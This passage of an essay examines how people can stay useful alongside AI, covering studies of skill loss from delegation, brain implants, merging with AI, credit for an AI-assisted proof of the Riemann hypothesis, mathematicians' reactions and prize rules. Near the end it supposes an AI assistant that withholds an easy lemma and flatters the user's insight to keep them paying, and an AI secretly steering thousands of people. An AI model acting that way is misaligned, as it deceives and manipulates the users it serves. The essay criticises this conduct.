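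To stay useful to an AI, people would do better to study its mistakes than to imitate its strengths, though developers will try to fix those mistakes too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes a program trained solely to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its attacks revealed that KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help. He was otherwise a far weaker player than his opponent and won because he knew about the weakness.

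### What people lose by handing work over

Most people use AI to get work done rather than to learn from it, and this can widen the capability gap from the human side.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports a randomised experiment on learning to program with AI. Fifty-two mostly junior developers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Developers who left the coding to the AI scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. The developers chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked more questions.

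Evidence from medicine suggests that experts can lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the comparison was not randomised, and the centres were also busier in the second period.

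AI seems to raise consultants' ability only while they have access to it. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), Wiles and colleagues gave more than 480 consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their training. On a coding task, those using ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it. When the ChatGPT users later answered coding questions without AI, they did no better than colleagues who had not done the task. In a 2025 study of 244 consultants at the same firm, Randazzo and colleagues found that about 27% had handed nearly the whole task to AI with little engagement. The researchers judged that this group was developing neither professional skills nor skill at using AI.

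These studies test people without AI, but the results matter even if people always have it. A programmer loses little by looking up a library's commands, but a partner who is supposed to catch the AI's errors must know enough to recognise them. The AI users in the programming experiment were weakest at finding bugs, so delegation can weaken the skill on which the human contribution depends.

How much people learn with an AI tool depends considerably on its design. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm. But working from hints takes longer than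 getting answers, so a company in a hurry has a reason to choose the ordinary chatbot.

### Implants, drugs and genes

Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain and turn them into text, speech or movement. In 2021 Willett and colleagues let a paralysed man write about 90 characters a minute, or roughly 18 words, by imagining handwriting. Two years later, another of their participants produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5% accuracy at about 32 words a minute with a man who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease.

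This is rapid progress, and it has changed some people's lives. But it restores an ability most people already have. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Sending information into the brain is harder. Implants can produce a feeling of touch or spots of light, but no device can make someone understand a proof they haven't studied.

A faster connection might not help much anyway. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. If they are right, the limit is in the brain rather than the fingers or eyes. Mathematicians could scroll through the Riemann proof in a few days, for example, and be no closer to understanding it.

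Other forms of enhancement offer even less. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo before they solved difficult packing puzzles. People on the drugs tried harder but chose worse moves. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos by their genes would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. A child selected this way and born in 2027 might start doing research around 2050.

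AI developers can retrain a model in months and copy it to thousands of machines, while each implant requires an operation and a long trial. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, treated its first patient in January 2024 and had about 20 patients two years later. None of these technologies now narrows either gap for a healthy researcher.

### Merging with AI

Some people think the only lasting answer is to merge with AI. Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that this was probably humanity's best-case scenario, because two species that want the same thing will come into conflict. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), expects tiny devices to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. The case for merging has some force because societies would have to enforce limits on AI forever, whereas if AI were part of a person, each improvement in AI would also improve that person.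 Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company in which OpenAI has invested, so he has a financial interest in one possible way of merging.

The main difficulty with merging is that a person with an AI in their head is still a human–AI team, with a better connection. If the brain keeps working at 10 bits a second while the AI gets faster every year, the human may eventually add nothing to the result. Merging would guarantee augmentation, perhaps a great deal, but not synergy.

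Advocates of implants can reply that an implanted AI could be part of the person, who would then have no gap to close. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner relies on it as other people rely on their brains. But the notebook in their example holds only what its owner decided to write down. It is harder to count an AI as part of its owner's thinking when it comes up with an idea the owner never had and cannot follow.

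Copying a human brain into a computer would remove the biological speed limit, but present methods are very far from making this possible. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record how the cells behave.

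## Is taking part still worthwhile if the AI could manage without us?

If people can't keep up with AI, they could still do research, just as they still play chess. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on what they want from it. A researcher may want to enjoy the work, get credit for a result, or know that somebody needed it, and AI threatens some of these more than others.

### What makes a result an achievement?

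Philosophers commonly hold that a result is somebody's achievement if it is valuable, difficult and due to that person. In Schwartz's satirical story *The Fate of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a company's AI agents are about to prove the hypothesis, and their managers let a travel influencer send the final prompt, "Do it up, Bro." The proof is valuable and was very hard to find, but it fails the last condition because it owes almost nothing to the influencer.

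The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for what workers lose when machines take over the parts of a job that earned praise. It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the output, whether the person produced it through more than luck, how much time and effort they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. They argue that automation often leaves people with less valuable tasks, requires less of them, and weakens the link between their effort and the product.

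A researcher who chooses the approach and leaves the decisive steps to an AI only partly meets their conditions. Suppose the researcher has trained for ten years and picks one of 20 possible approaches to a problem. The AI needs a week to explore each approach, and only the chosen one works.

- **Value.** If the AI had tried the approaches in random order, it would have needed 10.5 weeks on average, so the researcher saved about nine and a half weeks. If the laboratory could run 20 copies at once, the researcher saved no time, only computing costs. But if there had been a million approaches, the choice could have made the difference between a proof and no proof.
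- **Luck.** A random guess would succeed one time in 20. Someone who chose correctly on three such problems in a row would have only a one in 8,000 chance of doing so by luck, so a good record is evidence of skill.
- **Cost.** The ten years of training count, even if the choice took an afternoon. Danaher and Nyholm make the same allowance for a professional runner who finds a marathon easier than an amateur does. They don't count costs that people add just to earn more praise, so refusing the AI's help would not by itself make the proof a greater achievement.
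- **Voluntariness.** Nobody forced the researcher to take on the problem.

The researcher's achievement is therefore the choice of approach, and its size depends on how well the AI would have chosen alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real example, and nobody has tested whether Claude needed Alpöge to choose the setting.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several conceptual ambiguities. It is easy to confuse losing one kind of achievement with having fewer achievements overall. The mathematician Abhishek Saha spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken weeks. He felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and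 mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A conductor can deserve great credit without playing a note, so Saha may have exchanged many small achievements for a larger one, but only as long as the AI does worse work without a person directing it.

### Chess players and mountaineers

People still enjoy doing, and admire others for doing, things that machines do better. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of helicopter technology but not of mountaineering. A pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005, and most ascents on foot have taken place since.

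Chess has grown too. The website Chess.com opened in 2007, ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and some of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series. The international federation's list of rated players is also many times longer than in 1997, partly because the federation began to rate weaker players. These figures are good evidence that superhuman engines didn't put most people off chess, though they don't show that engines made it more popular.

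Someone who plays for pleasure loses little when a machine becomes stronger, but the best players may lose more. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who had wanted to be the best there was, retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said that even the world's best human player was no longer at the top.

Unlike a chess game, which starts afresh every time, a research problem can be used up. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Terence Tao said that you cannot unhear a spoiler, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, with his group making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the release to a company dynamiting an archaeological dig, handing over the dinosaur bones and driving off. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved less for the answer to her problem than for the years of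 quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it.

A mathematician could look for another proof without reading the AI's, just as thousands of people have climbed Everest without being the first. Students prove old theorems all the time. But the hobbyists who used to rebuild video games did it without pay, and enjoyment was not enough to keep their community going once AI could do the rebuilding. Their site, decomp.dev, closed in October.

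Research also differs from chess because people value it partly for results that somebody needs. Chess organisers can ban engines because the contest is the point, and nobody is worse off if two amateurs take five hours over a game. Medical researchers couldn't justify excluding AI on those grounds. If an AI could find a cancer drug in a week and scientists insisted on spending five years finding it themselves, patients would die so that the scientists could have the achievement.

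Pure mathematics is closer to a game, since a delay usually harms nobody. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers still doubts that the pleasure of solving problems is a good enough reason to hold AI back. He writes that solving a problem after months or years of struggle is deeply satisfying, but few people ever have that experience. He finds it hard to argue that everyone else should wait much longer for results on their account. His argument counts against withholding AI's results, but it gives no reason to stop doing mathematics by hand.

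### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI went well and nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy, as Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to study, exercise and practise. In *deep redundancy*, even those efforts are pointless, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and AI could put knowledge directly into their brains.

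Bostrom thinks a better culture of leisure could deal with shallow redundancy by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. A mathematician who lost a research post could still work hard to understand a theorem. In deep redundancy, the mathematician could have that understanding installed within hours, and would need a reason to study the theorem instead.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic about life in a world where AI could manage without us. He argues that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, and that AI could give people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Redundant people would fail that test, but Bostrom questions why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough, and on his own theory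 of meaning it can be.

Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom never says how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. If a mathematician has twice as much pleasure as before but no longer contributes anything, we can't say whether her life is better without deciding how much contributing is worth. Hammerton also notes that although Bostrom shows there is a plausible theory of meaning on which such lives go well, he doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

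The writer Calum Chace doubts that a solved world could exist, because solving one problem has always revealed several others. He may be right, but new problems would give people a purpose only if people were better than AI at solving them, or if somebody wanted humans to solve them.

### What mathematicians expect, and what they mind

In July 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia for the article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to devise new theories while AI filled in technical details. He expected mathematicians to change what they counted as a detail as AI improved, but said the joy of the subject "will not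 change".

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal at the same congress and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He was confident that AI would very soon be far better than people at the work professional mathematicians do now. When the reporter suggested that AI might not learn to build new theories, Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research.

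Events since then have mostly favoured Tsimerman. In February, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer had reassured a worried schoolboy that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). By August, James Maynard thought Claude's proof about the zeta function contained one. But Deng could still be right about the joy even if wrong about what AI can do. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for Codex, already tells it which methods to use because he wants it to help with his own ideas, not replace them. With a better model, he would give up more by making that choice, but it would not be irrational.

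Mathematicians also disagree about how much they would lose. GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem that Gowers loved and had thought hard about. He found it unpleasant "to have the rug pulled out from under my feet", but he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved. He had felt much the same when other people beat him to a result. He suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, just as nobody minds that most stars have no name and that astronomers don't usually name stars after themselves.

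Kirwin Hampshire finds no comfort in such adjustments. The Decoder quotes his view that creating new mathematics is one way people have encountered the divine, and he rejects the suggestion that mathematicians could keep writing proofs for fun. He imagines authors in a library that already holds every possible masterpiece, where a librarian finishes any story they start, in a million variations. He thinks they would probably keep writing, but asks why anyone would put them through it.

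Maynard was "super excited" to have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at last, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" to owe it to a machine, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren.

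Gowers worries most about the loss of a shared culture. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books would survive, but it would take decades before anyone could use them properly. AI could have the same effect more slowly if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to take part even if they don't enjoy it and AI reaches the results first. Collas (2026) makes a related point in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. AI can make a theorem easier to understand, but it can't understand it for someone else.

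This testimony helps show what people value, but not how common each view is. The congress took place before the October release, and the distressed accounts afterwards came from people who chose to write them. Some of the distress may also be wounded pride. Revue21's *Maths et IA* borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean shame" for the shame of seeing our creations surpass us, but adds that the mathematicians' protest is about more than their egos.

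### Who should get the million dollars?

The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to decide what kind of contribution deserves a prize. When it set the Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said in early December that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

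Because of the two-year wait after publication, the Clay Mathematics Institute could not award the prize before December 2028. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows it to give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or give none. It may also include someone whose earlier published work was crucial to the solution. If the institute ever considers Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, it could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

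The rules refer to persons and their heirs, so Claude is not an obvious candidate. But the rules don't say how much of the argument a person must have supplied. If the institute can't determine who deserves credit for a solution, it may withhold the prize. Alpöge's limited memory of who thought of what could therefore affect the decision, although the institute deliberates in secret and doesn't have to explain what it decides.

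One argument for paying Alpöge is that he chose the problem and the setting, and no other person has a better claim. The argument against is that a prize for solving the problem should go to whoever supplied the solution, and if that was mostly Claude, no person qualifies. By Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, Alpöge has achieved something, though less than if he had proved the hypothesis alone. The institute could recognise this by paying him and describing his part precisely in the citation.

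The rules provide only for solvers and authors of earlier work, not for anyone who explains the proof. Yet the institute requires that mathematicians accept the proof, and they may need somebody to make the Lean code intelligible first. That person could spend years making the prize payable and receive none of the money. If one person gets an AI to solve a problem with a single prompt and another makes the solution understandable, Gowers thinks most of the credit should go to the one who explains it. The mathematician David Bessis asked what incentive people would otherwise have to "sort out the mess", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

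### Needed, valued or arranged

Asking what would happen if a person stopped helps to separate the reasons for keeping them involved:

| Kind of work | If the person stopped | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The result would be worse, later or absent | A biologist spots that the AI has misread an experiment |
| Valued though unneeded | The result would be just as good, but somebody would miss the human part | A mathematician finds a proof by hand for an audience that enjoys watching |
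| Arranged | The result would be just as good, and only the person's sense of being useful would suffer | A laboratory asks a biologist to rank hypotheses and then ignores the ranking |

Arranged work does not have to be deceptive. People who do crosswords know the setter already has the answers. Airport scanners add pictures of fake weapons to images of real bags to keep staff alert, and the staff know this happens, but not when. Bostrom's artificial purpose could also avoid deception if people knew that the AI had invented their challenges.

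The biologist's case depends on what the managers tell them. If the managers explain that the rankings are practice in case the AI fails, the biologist can decide whether that is worth doing. If the managers say the rankings guide the experiments, they are lying, even if the biologist enjoys the work. The biologist might stay for ten years when they would rather have been teaching or spending time with their children. This kind of deception can also harm others. If a hospital keeps a physician on to approve AI recommendations but ignores every objection, patients will wrongly believe that somebody is protecting them.

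Deception is harder to notice when nobody tells an outright lie. Suppose an AI assistant finishes a proof but leaves out one easy lemma for its user to supply, then praises the user's insight. Its developer would have a commercial reason to encourage this, because people who feel useful may keep paying. A good test is whether the user would mind learning what the assistant had done. Someone who had chosen a setting that leaves them part of the proof wouldn't mind, but someone who had listed the lemma in a job application would. The assistant could pass the test by saying that it had a complete proof and asking whether the user wanted to prove the lemma themselves.

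Gowers suggests that if AI taught everyone privately, people might no longer know the same mathematics and so have nobody to discuss it with. A benign AI could fix this by teaching many people the same things, but he thinks a system capable of that kind of social engineering would raise safety problems. An AI that openly offered people a shared course would be much like a book club, whose members can leave and know that the club chooses what they read. But an AI that secretly steered thousands of people would have a worrying amount of influence, even if they were happier for it.

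### Who would pay?

Employers will pay for work they need, and a company may pay for arranged work if it keeps customers or staff happy. Work that people value but don't need is harder to fund. If an AI could prove a theorem for $1,000 and a mathematician needed a year and a $100,000 salary, anyone who paid the mathematician would have to want something besides the theorem.

Taking part could still be worthwhile as entertainment. Zeilberger (2026), in *Opinion 196*, expects mathematics to become like chess and Go, with about 50 professional "math grandmasters" competing in tournaments and everyone else proving theorems in their spare time. Audiences tend to follow a few stars, so tournaments would support very few of today's mathematicians.

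Universities could pay many more people, because students still need teachers and may learn better from someone who does research. The public could also fund mathematicians as insurance against the loss of expertise that Gowers fears. Their work would then be needed after all, because someone would have to judge what an AI had done if it failed or turned out to be untrustworthy. But this benefit is easy to overlook until something goes wrong. The mathematician Hannah Fry, quoted in The Week, asks how anyone will justify funding a university department if AI advances knowledge faster and more cheaply. Two people at the July congress pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

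Failing all that, people could take part unpaid, in their own time. This would suit many people who do mathematics for pleasure, provided they had another income. It would be much harder for someone like Chu, who had been looking forward to years of uninterrupted thought.
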